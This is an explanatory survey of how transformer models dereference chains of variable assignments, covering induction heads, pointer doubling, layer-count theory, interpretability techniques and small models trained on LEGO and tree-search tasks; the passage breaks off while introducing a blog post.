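# How Transformers Follow Chains of Variable Assignments

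## Assignment chains and how a transformer processes them

An assignment gives a variable a value, and that value can be another variable. Dereferencing means finding the constant that a variable finally stands for, by following its assignments back. Researchers study this skill in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with short programs that contain nothing except assignments and one question. A typical program mixes two chains:

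```
a = 3
d = 7
b = a
e = d
c = b
f = e
print(c)
```

The last line is a query for c. Line five sets c to b, line three sets b to a, and line one sets a to 3, so the answer is 3. The variables d, e and f don't affect the answer, but they make the task harder. The constant nearest to the query is 7, so a model that had only learned to copy a nearby number would answer incorrectly.

Lines one, three and five form an assignment chain, in which the first variable is assigned a constant and each later variable takes its value from the one before it. The constant, here 3, is called the root value and is the correct answer. A distractor chain consists of assignments in the same program that don't affect the queried variable. Here d, e and f form a separate distractor chain, but a distractor can also branch off the queried variable's chain. If the program included the line g = b, for example, g would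 share two assignments with c without affecting it. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses both kinds, in programs of sixteen assignments and a query. If a program has only one chain, copying its only constant always gives the right answer. A blind guess between the root values is right half the time with two separate chains and a third of the time with three, so accuracy should be compared with that baseline.

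A hop means following one assignment, including the one that holds the constant. Getting from c to 3 takes three hops (c = b, b = a, a = 3), so the chain length is also three. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) count this way in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, as do Wu and colleagues, who use the term referential depth. Counting only the moves from variable to variable gives two, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. The harder version of the task requires a direct answer, so the model must produce 3 immediately. The task is much easier if the model may first write out "c is b, b is a", because it can then take the hops one at a time in its output.

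### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer first splits its text into tokens. In these programs, most tokens are single characters. For example, the model that Wu and colleagues trained receives the line a=3 as the four tokens a, =, 3 and a line break. For each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in that model) known as the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. The layers then run in order, and each one reads from the vectors and adds its result to them.

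*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Different directions of the same vector can hold different information, so the vector at the token 3 can store both "this is a 3" and "the variable on this line is a". Everything below depends on both being stored there.

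Most layers have two parts. A small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector on its own. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Nothing else in the model moves information between positions, so every hop from one line to another has to go through them. At each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j:

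$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)},\qquad \text{output}_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weight A_ij is the share of its reading that position i takes from position j. A close match between query and key gives a large weight, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values, passed through a matrix W_O, to the vector at position i. Queries and keys settle where a head reads; values settle what it brings back. ("Value" in this sense has nothing to do with the value of a variable.)

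Both sums stop at i because this type of language model lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. The question comes after b = a, so the model's computation at b = a cannot depend on which variable the question names. Each layer also computes all positions simultaneously from the output of previous layers. If line three needs a result from line two, an earlier layer must have computed that result. This is why the number of layers limits the length of chain that a model can follow in a direct answer.

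### Looking up one variable

Even one hop requires some setup. Suppose the program is `a = 3` and the model must give the value of `a`. A head at the final token has to read from the position of the `3`, but the vector there initially encodes only a 3. A query for `a` would match the earlier `a` instead, and the head could copy only `a` from there.

Fixing this takes two layers. Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in small attention-only models and called the second-layer component an induction head. In the first layer, a head at each token reads the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the vector. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. If a text contains A B and then A again, the query from the second A matches the key at B, because B's vector now records that A came before it. The head then copies B forward, which raises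 the probability that B comes next. The mechanism also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so ordinary statistics about which word follows which cannot explain it.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a variant that handles actual variables. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sums such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19, with addition modulo 59. In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the position of its constant. It also copies the operands of the sum, including the name b, to the final token, an equals sign. In the second layer, the matching score is highest where the two names agree, so attention copies 17 to the final token, and a feed-forward network does the addition. The model's input omits the equals signs inside assignments, so each constant directly follows its variable. With those signs included, the first-layer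 head has to attend two tokens back instead of one.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes this pattern in programming terms. One copy of a reference, the address, is stored next to the content to be fetched. Another copy, the pointer, is stored at the token that will receive the content. When the two match, the attention head dereferences the pointer and copies the content to that token.

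### Two ways to follow a longer chain

Suppose a transformer is given the program a=3, b=a, c=b and asked for the value of c. One lookup returns b, and the remaining steps, from b to a and from a to 3, can happen in either of two places.

A transformer can follow the chain backward from the final token. In layer 1, the token to the right of each equals sign copies the name on the left, so the 3 carries the name a, the a on line two carries b, and the b on line three carries c. In layer 2, the final token matches the name c on line three and copies b. In layer 3, it uses b as its query, matches line two and copies a. In layer 4, it uses a to match line one and copies 3.

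Alternatively, the transformer can work out the value on each program line before the final token looks one up. Layer 1 is the same. In layer 2, the right-hand token of line two matches the name a on line one and copies 3. In layer 3, the right-hand token of line three matches the name b on line two, where the 3 is now stored, and copies it. The final token then needs only one lookup, in layer 4.

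| After layer | Walking back: final token | Resolving at the lines: b=a | Resolving at the lines: c=b | Resolving at the lines: final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | 3 | b | c |
| 3 | a | 3 | 3 | c |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In this plain form, both methods need k+1 layers for k hops. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, give that count for the walk, which they observed in a three-layer transformer trained on two-hop problems. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found a similar method in a model that searches for paths in a tree. Its heads move one edge per layer from the goal towards the root, so a model with L layers can climb at most L−1 edges this way.

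The second method resolves each line before the model reads the question, so it works out the distractor chains too, whereas the walk follows only the chain in question. The second method also requires each line's parent to appear above it, as in any program that defines variables before using them. The walk works in any order, because the whole program precedes the question. Guo and colleagues always put the first hop before the second in their data, so the model could not have resolved the earlier line on reaching it. Their setting therefore favours work done later in the text.

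A line also doesn't have to wait for its parent to finish. In layer 2, line three could already copy `a` from line two and so point two lines up. A method called pointer doubling uses this to follow k hops in about log2 k steps. Instead of the constant itself, a line can pass on a mark of which chain it belongs to, which Jin and colleagues call a relay, and a late layer can then copy the root value. Trained models can combine these methods, with the lines resolving part of a chain and the final token resolving the rest.

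### Patching, probing and ablation

Both methods output 3, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Researchers have to look inside the model, and they mainly use three techniques to do so.

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. For example, we can run the model on a=3, b=a, c=b, then on the same program with a=9, and save the vectors from the second run. We then repeat the first run with one vector replaced by its counterpart. If the answer changes to 9, the vector at that layer carried the root value that produced the answer. Patching the right-hand token of line two after layer 2 distinguishes two possible mechanisms. If each line resolves its own variable, the answer becomes 9. If the final token instead traces the chain backward, the answer stays 3 because line two never held the constant.

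When Wu and colleagues did this for the chain b=8, q=b, z=q, the effects appeared at the right-hand tokens of those three lines and then at the query, as resolution at the lines predicts. However, changing the root value is a poor way to study the walk. The pointers b and a that pass through the final token are the same in both runs, so swapping them has no effect. Jin and colleagues therefore also redirect single pointers, the equivalent of turning b=a into b=d, and trace the effects of that change.

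A successful patch shows that a state causally affects the output on the inputs tested, but not what role the state plays. Brinkmann and colleagues get stronger evidence by swapping a head's output between problems that their account treats as equivalent. If the account is right, the swap should not hurt performance, which stayed close to 100% for paths of up to L−1 edges. Even the results of a good set of such tests can be consistent with more than one algorithm, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests.

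A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's internal state. Brinkmann and colleagues used one to check the copying step in layer 1. The probe tried to identify each edge of a tree from the edge's second token, and its F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. Probes can also help test whether a model updates a record as it reads or gathers information once the question is known. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B stories in which objects move between boxes, followed by a question about one box. Probes at the last token identified which of all the boxes held an object less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, compared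 with about 50% by chance. This favours the second explanation. But the stories name each object outright, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this removes the incentive to update a record along the way, so the finding may not apply to chains of variables.

A probe can read a value from a model's activations even if the model never computed it. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) probed Qwen2.5-7B on small systems of equations before the model had written any steps, and read one intermediate result, b, correctly in 50.5% of cases. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated the measurement and got 64%, but by a criterion fixed in advance it found no evidence that the model computes b that early. The two numbers that add up to b were readable almost perfectly at the end of its equation, and a classifier with access to both can predict their sum better than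 chance even if the model hasn't added them.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Wu and colleagues probed their model at the line breaks for the value of every variable. The best layer gave 30.87% accuracy on assigned variables, although the model answers over 99.9% of test programs correctly and patching traces the root value through it. They conclude that the model routes the bindings it needs and keeps no complete record of the program. That seems right for the line breaks, but the patching effects appeared at the right-hand tokens, which these probes did not read.

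Ablation tests whether a component is needed by removing it, usually by setting a head's output to zero or cutting its attention to certain positions, and measuring how much worse the model performs. Removing almost any ten heads hurts performance somewhat, so a careful study also removes random heads from the same layers for comparison. Jin and colleagues removed ten heads from a version of Qwen3-8B they had adapted to long chains. The heads were ones that read from a line's parent, and accuracy fell from 89% to 53%. Removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it by only six points. An ablation without effect is harder to interpret because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one head can do a job that another would otherwise do, so removing either may change very little.

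Assignment chains suit these techniques because the task has one exact answer and a well-known correct algorithm. An experimenter can list the intermediate results in advance (b, then a, then 3) and search the model for them. The experimenter can also vary the chain length, number of distractors or order of lines while keeping the rest fixed, and use random names and constants to keep the model from recalling the answer from its training text. The task also isolates variable binding, the association of a name with its current value. A conventional computer does this with addressable memory, but a transformer has no built-in operation for it. Critics of neural networks have long argued that these networks can bind variables only by implementing a symbolic machine.

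## What theory says about chain length and number of layers

Both methods in the table above need one layer to copy names and then one layer for each hop. This suggests that a model with L layers can follow about L hops and fails on longer chains.

Some trained models behave this way. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with two to four hops. The prompt contained only the question, so the models had to recall the facts from training. In a model that had learned four hops, the intermediate people appeared in successively deeper layers. The number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of this kind, but only for models whose attention patterns don't depend on the question.

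The rule doesn't always hold, because pointer doubling can follow k hops in about log2 k layers when the whole chain is in the prompt.

### The k-hop task

The proof comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. They work with plain strings of tokens instead of programs, and extend the lookup that an induction head performs. One hop starts at a token, goes back to the last earlier occurrence of the same token, and lands on the token right after it. For a string X of N tokens, this means

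$$\text{find}^1(i)=\max\big(\{0\}\cup\{j\le i: X_{j-1}=X_i\}\big),\qquad \text{find}^k(i)=\text{find}^1\big(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

The k-hop induction heads task is to output the token at position find^k(i), or a "no answer" symbol if find^k(i) is 0. For example, the string `baebcabebdea` ends in `a`. The previous `a` is the sixth token and a `b` follows it, so one hop gives `b`. The last `b` before that one is the fourth token and a `c` follows it, so two hops give `c`. There is no earlier `c`, so three hops give no answer.

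Sanford and colleagues prove that for every number of hops k, some causal transformer (one whose positions cannot read later text) solves this task with ⌊log2 k⌋+2 layers. It needs only one attention head per layer, and the length of its vectors doesn't grow with the text. The only condition is that the vocabulary has no more symbols than the text has tokens. For example, 5 layers are enough for 8 hops, and 12 are enough for 1,024.

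### Pointer doubling on an eight-hop chain

Suppose a program has eight lines, a=3, b=a, c=b, d=c, e=d, f=e, g=f, h=g, followed by a query for h. The answer is eight hops away. Without the equals signs and line breaks, the program becomes a string for the k-hop task, `a3bacbdcedfegfhg`, followed by the query `h`.

The first two layers perform the induction lookup, but in layer 2 each position also stores a pointer, the position number of the token it copies. The `b` on line three now points to the `a` on line two, and the final `h` points to the `g` on line eight.

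From layer 3 on, every position attends to the position it points to and copies the pointer stored there. In layer 3, the final `h` attends to the `g` on line eight and copies its pointer to the `f` on line seven, two hops back from the `h`. In layer 4, the `h` attends to that `f`, whose own pointer now also reaches two hops back, and copies its pointer to the `d` on line five. In layer 5, it attends to the `d` and copies its pointer, which by then reaches four hops back, to the 3.

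| Position | Layer 1: name on its left | Layer 2: 1 hop | Layer 3: 2 hops | Layer 4: 4 hops | Layer 5: 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a=3 | a | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a in b=a | b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b in c=b | c | a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| c in d=c | d | b | a | 3 | 3 |
| d in e=d | e | c | b | 3 | 3 |
| e in f=e | f | d | c | a | 3 |
| f in g=f | g | e | d | b | 3 |
| g in h=g | h | f | e | c | 3 |
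| final h | not needed | g | f | d | 3 |

Unlike the original construction, the table has the 3 point to itself, so a line that has reached it stays there. In the k-hop task, a pointer that runs past the start of the chain is lost. With this change, five layers handle every chain of up to eight hops, and L layers handle chains of up to 2^(L−2) hops. A chain of five, six or seven hops therefore takes five layers with this method, whereas the theorem's formula gives four because it rounds the logarithm down. Layers 3, 4 and 5 do exactly the same thing, so the method suits looped models, which run one block of layers repeatedly.

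To let a head with short vectors attend to a stored position, Sanford and colleagues place the N positions at equal distances around a circle. The query is the point for the stored position s, and the key for each position j is the point for j. Their dot product is cos(2π(s−j)/N), which equals 1 at j = s and is smaller everywhere else. The gap between the largest and second-largest products shrinks roughly as 1/N², so the head multiplies all its scores by a large factor, which puts nearly all the attention on s.

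Telling neighbouring points on the circle apart takes numbers with about log N bits, so the vectors have a fixed length but their entries become more precise as the text grows. The construction depends on this growing precision. According to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, can express everything that a transformer with fixed precision can. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that basic C-RASP, which has no access to position numbers, cannot express the k-hop task for any k, even one hop. The need for growing precision has little practical effect on short programs, since seven bits are enough to count 128 positions.

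Doubling also works when chains branch. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a model that searches a directed graph one move at a time. Before each move, a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether the target lies within 1+2^(k−3) edges along some branch. That is 2 edges for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. Ma and Sojoudi checked their proofs with Lean, a proof assistant. Their model is less restricted than a language model, because each position can also read from later positions and the model's vectors grow longer with the number of nodes.

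### One layer cannot manage a single hop

The construction uses two layers for one hop, and a transformer of modest size cannot do it with one. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove this in a short follow-up, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, without relying on any unproven assumption. Their hard input is a row of token pairs followed by a question mark. The second token of each pair is an arbitrary bit. The first is 0 in every pair except one, where it is a question mark, and the model has to output the bit in that pair.

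In a one-layer model, the vector that a head reads at each bit contains only the bit and its position. No earlier layer has copied over whether a question mark comes before the bit, so the final token's attention score for the bit cannot depend on that. Each head therefore adds up the bits with the same relative weights wherever the question mark is. The model must recover whichever bit the question mark selects from these sums, so the sums must preserve all the bits. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision per number, the product h·m·p must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, h and m can stay constant, and p need only grow as the logarithm of the length.

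Adding heads doesn't remove the problem. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads and no feed-forward network cannot solve the (k+1)-hop task. Ma and Sojoudi find a similar gap between one and two layers in graph search. On dense graphs with N nodes, the same product must grow as N² for one layer, while about N log N is enough for two.

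These results describe how the required model size grows with chain length, so they rule out very little for short programs. A sixteen-line program has about 64 tokens, while a single attention head that outputs 512 16-bit numbers can pass on 8,192 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a wide one-layer model that could in principle carry the whole program to the final token and resolve the chain there, although training is unlikely to find such a solution.

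### A lower bound that rests on a conjecture

Sanford and colleagues give evidence that no method can solve the k-hop task with far fewer than log2 k layers. Their argument uses the Massively Parallel Computation model, in which many machines split an input too large for any one of them. The machines work in rounds. In each round, every machine computes on the data it has, and then all the machines exchange messages. They can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, with one group of machines handling the tokens, another the score for each pair of tokens, and a third the sums. A very shallow transformer for the k-hop task would therefore yield a very fast parallel algorithm.

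The one-versus-two-cycles conjecture concerns machines that receive the edges of a graph in no particular order and must determine whether the graph is one ring of N nodes or two separate rings of N/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so looking at a node's neighbours doesn't distinguish the graphs. According to the conjecture, if each machine's memory is much smaller than the input, the number of rounds of communication they need grows at least as fast as log N.

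To connect the two, Sanford and colleagues turn the ring problem into a k-hop question. They write each edge as nine tokens, arranged so that two hops move one step along the ring. Because hops always lead backward in the text, the researchers repeat the whole list of edges k/2 times to leave room for the walk. After k hops, the walk has taken k/2 steps, which brings it back to its start if the graph is two rings of k/2 nodes each, or to the far side if it is one ring of k nodes.

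If the conjecture holds, a causal transformer that solves the k-hop task needs a number of layers that grows at least as fast as log k, provided that its width times its number of heads stays below about k (formally, k^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0). The result also requires k to grow as a power of the text length. That power can be at most 1/2, because the repeated list takes up about 9k²/2 tokens.

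As of October 2026, the conjecture had been neither proved nor refuted. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) describes it as "widely believed" and uses it to explain why basic graph problems resist faster algorithms. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026) lists ways around the barrier, but they depend on extra information, such as a drawing of the graph with coordinates for every node. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) reports that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that some problem solvable in logarithmic memory has no parallel algorithm with fewer than about log N rounds, so a refutation would mean that every such problem has one. Pointer doubling would still work, but there would no longer be a reason to think it is close to the best possible.

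The width condition limits the bound more than the conjecture does. For the model that Wu and colleagues trained, with 512 numbers per vector, the bound applies only to chains of several hundred hops or more, far longer than any in their programs. A wide, shallow model that followed ten hops would therefore not contradict the bound.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast attention mechanisms* that the link to parallel machines is also loose. The simulation may need as many as N² machines, so transformers may be strictly more powerful than the parallel algorithms to which the proof compares them. Liu and colleagues close most of that gap for a kind of attention that takes less computation, reads only from close matches and still solves the k-hop task in about log k layers. Their work does not change the bound for standard transformers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* proves unconditionally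 that each extra layer lets fixed-precision transformers solve some new problem, but the problems in its proof are not k-hop problems.

### When every hop does cost a layer

Doubling works because a line can combine hops before the question arrives. When lines cannot do this, the rule of one layer per hop applies again. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves this for one such task without relying on any unproven conjecture.

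In their task, a chain of functions stands in the prompt, and each step takes two inputs: the result of the previous step and an extra number. The extra numbers come at the very end. In terms of programs, it is as if line five read "f is either d or e, depending on switch five", with all the switches printed after the last line. No line can resolve itself in advance, since it cannot read the switches, and preparing for every possible setting would take too much room. The final token has to do the steps itself. Chen and colleagues show that a causal transformer with L layers fails to compose L functions if

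$$H\,d\,p\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of heads, d their dimension, p the precision in bits and n the length of the prompt. With L+1 layers, a very small model succeeds. If positions can also read later text, the switches reach the lines, and about log L layers are enough.

The inequality holds only for prompts far longer than any real one. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even a tiny model with H·d·p = 1,024 satisfies it only if the prompt has at least 2^2560 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) makes the same point and uses the theorem only as a conceptual guide. The reason behind the theorem, that a line cannot use information that comes after it, still applies to real models.

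Recurrent networks, which read a text from left to right and carry forward a summary of fixed size, also lack the shortcut. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a network needs either k layers or a width of at least about N/k^6 for the k-hop task. The same result holds for newer designs such as Mamba that behave like recurrent networks when they run. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k written tokens unless it is very large.

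### Where the k-hop task and assignment programs part ways

The k-hop task is not quite dereferencing. In a program with equals signs, every variable on the left is followed by one, so the hop rule, applied literally, returns "=". The rule can still fail without the signs. In `a3bacb`, followed by a query for `a`, the last earlier `a` is the right-hand side of `b=a`, so the rule returns `c` instead of 3. The same error occurs whenever two lines use the same variable, as they do when a distractor branches off the main chain.

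A transformer can avoid this if layer 1 copies the left-hand name only to the right-hand token of its own line and layer 2 matches only those tokens. This adds no layers, so the logarithmic layer count also holds for programs. Matching the latest earlier occurrence also works for programs that assign the same variable twice, because each line should use a variable's value at the time the line runs.

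The other difference is that the k-hop task fixes the number of hops in advance, while in a program the model has to find where the chain ends. In the table above, the constant points to itself, so extra hops don't change the answer. A trained model has to learn some equivalent, or it would stop too early on some chains or go too far on others.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

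All of these constructions show only that suitable weights exist in an idealised transformer. Sanford and colleagues let each position apply any function to its own vector, even a different function at each position, and restrict only how positions exchange information. A real layer has to approximate those functions with a feed-forward network of limited size. By the count above, 36 layers would be enough for 2^34 hops, more than any prompt could hold, so a shortage of layers cannot by itself explain why pretrained models follow much shorter chains when tested.

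Training may not find weights that solve the task, even if they exist. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study this with a related task, in which k reorderings of N items in the prompt alternate with k hidden reorderings that the model must learn. A transformer with log2 k + 1 layers can solve it by doubling, although the size of its vectors has to grow with both k and N. But Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of examples or a running time exponential in k if it sees only full-length examples and learns from averages over them, as gradient descent does. Roughly, a model that has some of the hidden reorderings right still gets answers that look random, so it gets no signal that it has made progress.

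If the training data also contains shorter problems, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on pairs of reorderings, gradient descent learns the full task from a number of examples polynomial in k and N. This holds whether the short problems come first or all lengths are mixed together. The problems of each length train one layer to handle twice as many pairs as the layer before it.

Yao and colleagues found that about 20,000 questions were enough for two hops on their larger data set, but three hops took ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many. Training on easier questions first reduced the need for extra data but did not remove it. Assignment programs should be easier to learn than either task because they contain no hidden facts, so the model has to learn one general lookup instead of a separate table of facts for each hop. The exponential bound therefore doesn't apply to them directly,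 though the advice to include short chains probably does.

Proofs that training reaches such a solution so far exist only for simplified settings. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient training leads a two-layer model to the correct search procedure on graphs it has never seen, but they fix the first layer by hand, start the second from carefully chosen weights and use specially constructed training data. They don't prove this for the deeper models that look further ahead. For k-hop chains, the evidence that training can find a solution close to doubling is experimental. It starts with Sanford and colleagues, who trained models of two to six layers and found that each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops.

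## Small transformers trained on reference chains

Sanford and colleagues trained their models on the k-hop task itself. Other researchers have trained small transformers on assignment chains, or on problems with the same structure, and examined how the models use their layers. Some of these models move about one hop per layer, while others resolve many lines at once and get much further along the chain.

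### LEGO: chains of plus and minus signs

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, built an early task of this kind. A program consists of clauses in random order, such as d=-c; b=-a; c=+b; a=+1. One clause sets a variable to the constant, and every other clause either copies its parent's value or flips the sign. In this example, a is 1, b and c are −1, and d is 1. Most of the experiments use a single chain of twelve clauses with no distractor chains. The constant is always 1, so finding it doesn't help the model, which has to work out the sign at every hop. A guess is right half the time.

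The model reads the whole program and outputs each variable's value at the left-hand token of its clause. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained it on the correct values of only the first six variables in each chain, which are one to six hops from the constant, and then tested it on all twelve. Because the clauses come in random order, the first six variables can appear anywhere in the text, so unfamiliar positions can't explain a failure on the last six.

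Two twelve-layer models, BERT and ALBERT, were trained from random weights. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, has separate weights in every layer. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve, which makes it a looped model. In both models, each position can read later text as well as earlier text, so the model can look up a clause's parent whether it comes before or after the clause.

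Both models learned the task when training covered all twelve variables. When it covered only six, BERT did slightly better than chance on the seventh variable, while ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and still beat chance on the ninth. ALBERT's advantage doesn't seem to come from having far fewer weights than BERT, because a thinner BERT with about as many weights as ALBERT failed even on variables it had trained on.

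Linear probes suggest that ALBERT follows the chain in a loop. Zhang and colleagues trained one probe per layer to read each variable's value. In ALBERT, the layer at which a value became readable rose roughly in step with the variable's position in the chain. BERT showed this pattern less clearly. Zhang and colleagues then trained ALBERT with its layer applied a random number of times, between 6 and 12, for each training batch. This favors a model that resolves one clause per pass and keeps the values it has already found, and it clearly improved accuracy on the longer chains.

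A BERT pretrained on ordinary text also did far better on the second half of the chain than a BERT trained from random weights. Before seeing any LEGO program, the pretrained BERT already had two useful kinds of attention head. In association heads, each token attends to other occurrences of the same token anywhere in the text, which connects the a in b=-a with the a in a=+1. In manipulation heads, each token attends to its neighbours, which moves a value from one side of a clause to the other. The advantage didn't depend on the usual meanings of "=" and "-", since replacing them with arbitrary symbols made no difference.

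To test whether these heads explain the advantage, Zhang and colleagues took a BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to reproduce the two patterns on sequences of random tokens. This model recovered much of the pretrained model's advantage without ever seeing real text. This supports the idea that following a chain depends mostly on two simple ways of moving information, and that models can learn both from ordinary text alone.

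BERT and ALBERT don't seem to need a layer for every hop. Versions with fewer than twelve layers could learn chains of twelve clauses, and the pretrained twelve-layer BERT did well on chains of twenty after training on the first fourteen variables. Pointer doubling could explain this, since signs can be combined before any value is known. For example, c=+b and b=-a give c=-a. But these models can also get some answers right without following the chain.

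### The shortcut in LEGO

The last variable of a chain appears only once in the program, while every other variable appears twice. Its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is even or odd, so a model can predict it by identifying the variable that appears once and counting the minus signs. When training covered all twelve variables, models that started from random weights learned the last variable before almost all the others. Its accuracy later dropped and then rose again together with the rest, which suggests that the models replaced this shortcut with a method that works on every variable.

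The shortcut makes models worse at longer chains. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on the first five variables and others on the first five plus the last. The second group did worse on the variables right after the fifth, although it had strictly more information. Counting minus signs would also fail if the program contained a second chain, because that chain's minus signs would be added to the total. Distractor chains therefore remove a class of shortcuts as well as lowering the score of a blind guess.

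In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained models of many sizes on LEGO chains of four clauses and tested them on six. A BERT with only two layers could learn four clauses if it had enough attention heads, but BERT models of nearly every size did poorly on the fifth clause. ALBERT needed about one layer per hop, plus a layer or so, since it took at least four layers to learn four clauses and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth.

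Redman and colleagues then looked at attention in a six-layer ALBERT and a six-layer BERT, each with one head per layer. In ALBERT, the tokens of a clause attended mostly to the preceding clause, as a loop would require. In BERT's later layers, tokens from all clauses attended to a single token in the first clause, which they took as a sign of a shortcut. This pattern alone isn't conclusive, because pointer doubling would also end with every clause reading from the start of the chain. BERT's failure on longer chains is better evidence for the shortcut. Redman and colleagues didn't intervene on the attention heads, and they note that causal tests are still needed to show that ALBERT runs a loop.

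Once BERT had learned a shortcut, further training didn't easily remove it. In another experiment, Redman and colleagues trained the small models on a simple version of the task, then gradually mixed in other versions. ALBERT ended up about as accurate as if it had trained on the full task from the start, but BERT did not.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In LEGO, every variable is an output, but Brinkmann and colleagues gave their model only one goal per problem. The model receives the edges of a random tree with 16 nodes, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and then the root. It has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. An edge from A to B works like the line b = a, because every node except the root has exactly one parent. To choose the next node, the model can start at the goal and climb until it reaches a child of the last node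 in the path.

The model has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them.

Layer 1 copies each upper node's name to its lower node and the goal to the final position. In each of layers 2 to 6, a head at the final position then finds the edge whose lower node matches the node currently stored at that position, and copies the edge's upper node. These heads work like induction heads in reverse, retrieving the token before the match instead of the one after it. With one in each of these five layers, the model can climb at most five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads deduction heads and the method backward chaining.

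They tested this account with causal scrubbing, which swaps a head's output between equivalent problems. Two trees are equivalent for a head if the head should deliver the same node in both. That node is one edge above the goal for the head in layer 2, two edges above for the head in layer 3, and so on. The swaps did almost no harm on paths of up to five edges, which supports the account.

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed most of the test. The heads in layers 5 and 6 did not, and after the swaps the model made confident errors. So those two layers must do something else when the goal is too far away.

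The model also uses positions it no longer needs, such as commas or nodes whose names it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In layer 1, the model assigns each register token a node as a subgoal, usually the same node from one tree to the next, and the deduction heads climb from there. These climbs happen in parallel, before the model has read the real goal. The final position can then join the paths. If it has climbed from the goal G through C to B, and a register token has climbed from B through E to A, the final position can reach A by copying the register token's path.

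A linear probe recovered these partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing the register tokens' vectors with vectors from other trees had no effect on performance when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but hurt it significantly beyond that.

The last two layers also contain a simpler fallback. Their heads lower the score of each edge's lower node and raise the score of its upper node, except for edges that start at the current node. Leaves elsewhere in the tree therefore get low scores, while children of the current node that have children of their own get high scores. This gives the model a good guess, because a goal that is still far away can't lie below a leaf.

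Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on edges in random order but analyzed only lists that start at the leaves and end at the root. In such a list, an edge's parent edge always comes later, and a position in this model cannot attend to later positions. The model therefore cannot trace an edge's path to the root at that edge's position and has to do it near the end of the list. Testing lists that start at the root would show whether the model resolves edges as it reads them when the order allows it. Preliminary observations of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The model also uses separate tokens for a node as the upper and lower end of an edge, which makes matching easier than in a program.

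### Training on every variable in the program

*More Layers Unlock 2n Transformer Context Depth with Divide and Conquer* is an informal, unsigned blog post by a single author. It describes chatbot tests from July 2025, and the "2n" in the title stands for 2^n. The post uses Wu and colleagues' assignment task but changes both the programs and the training signal.

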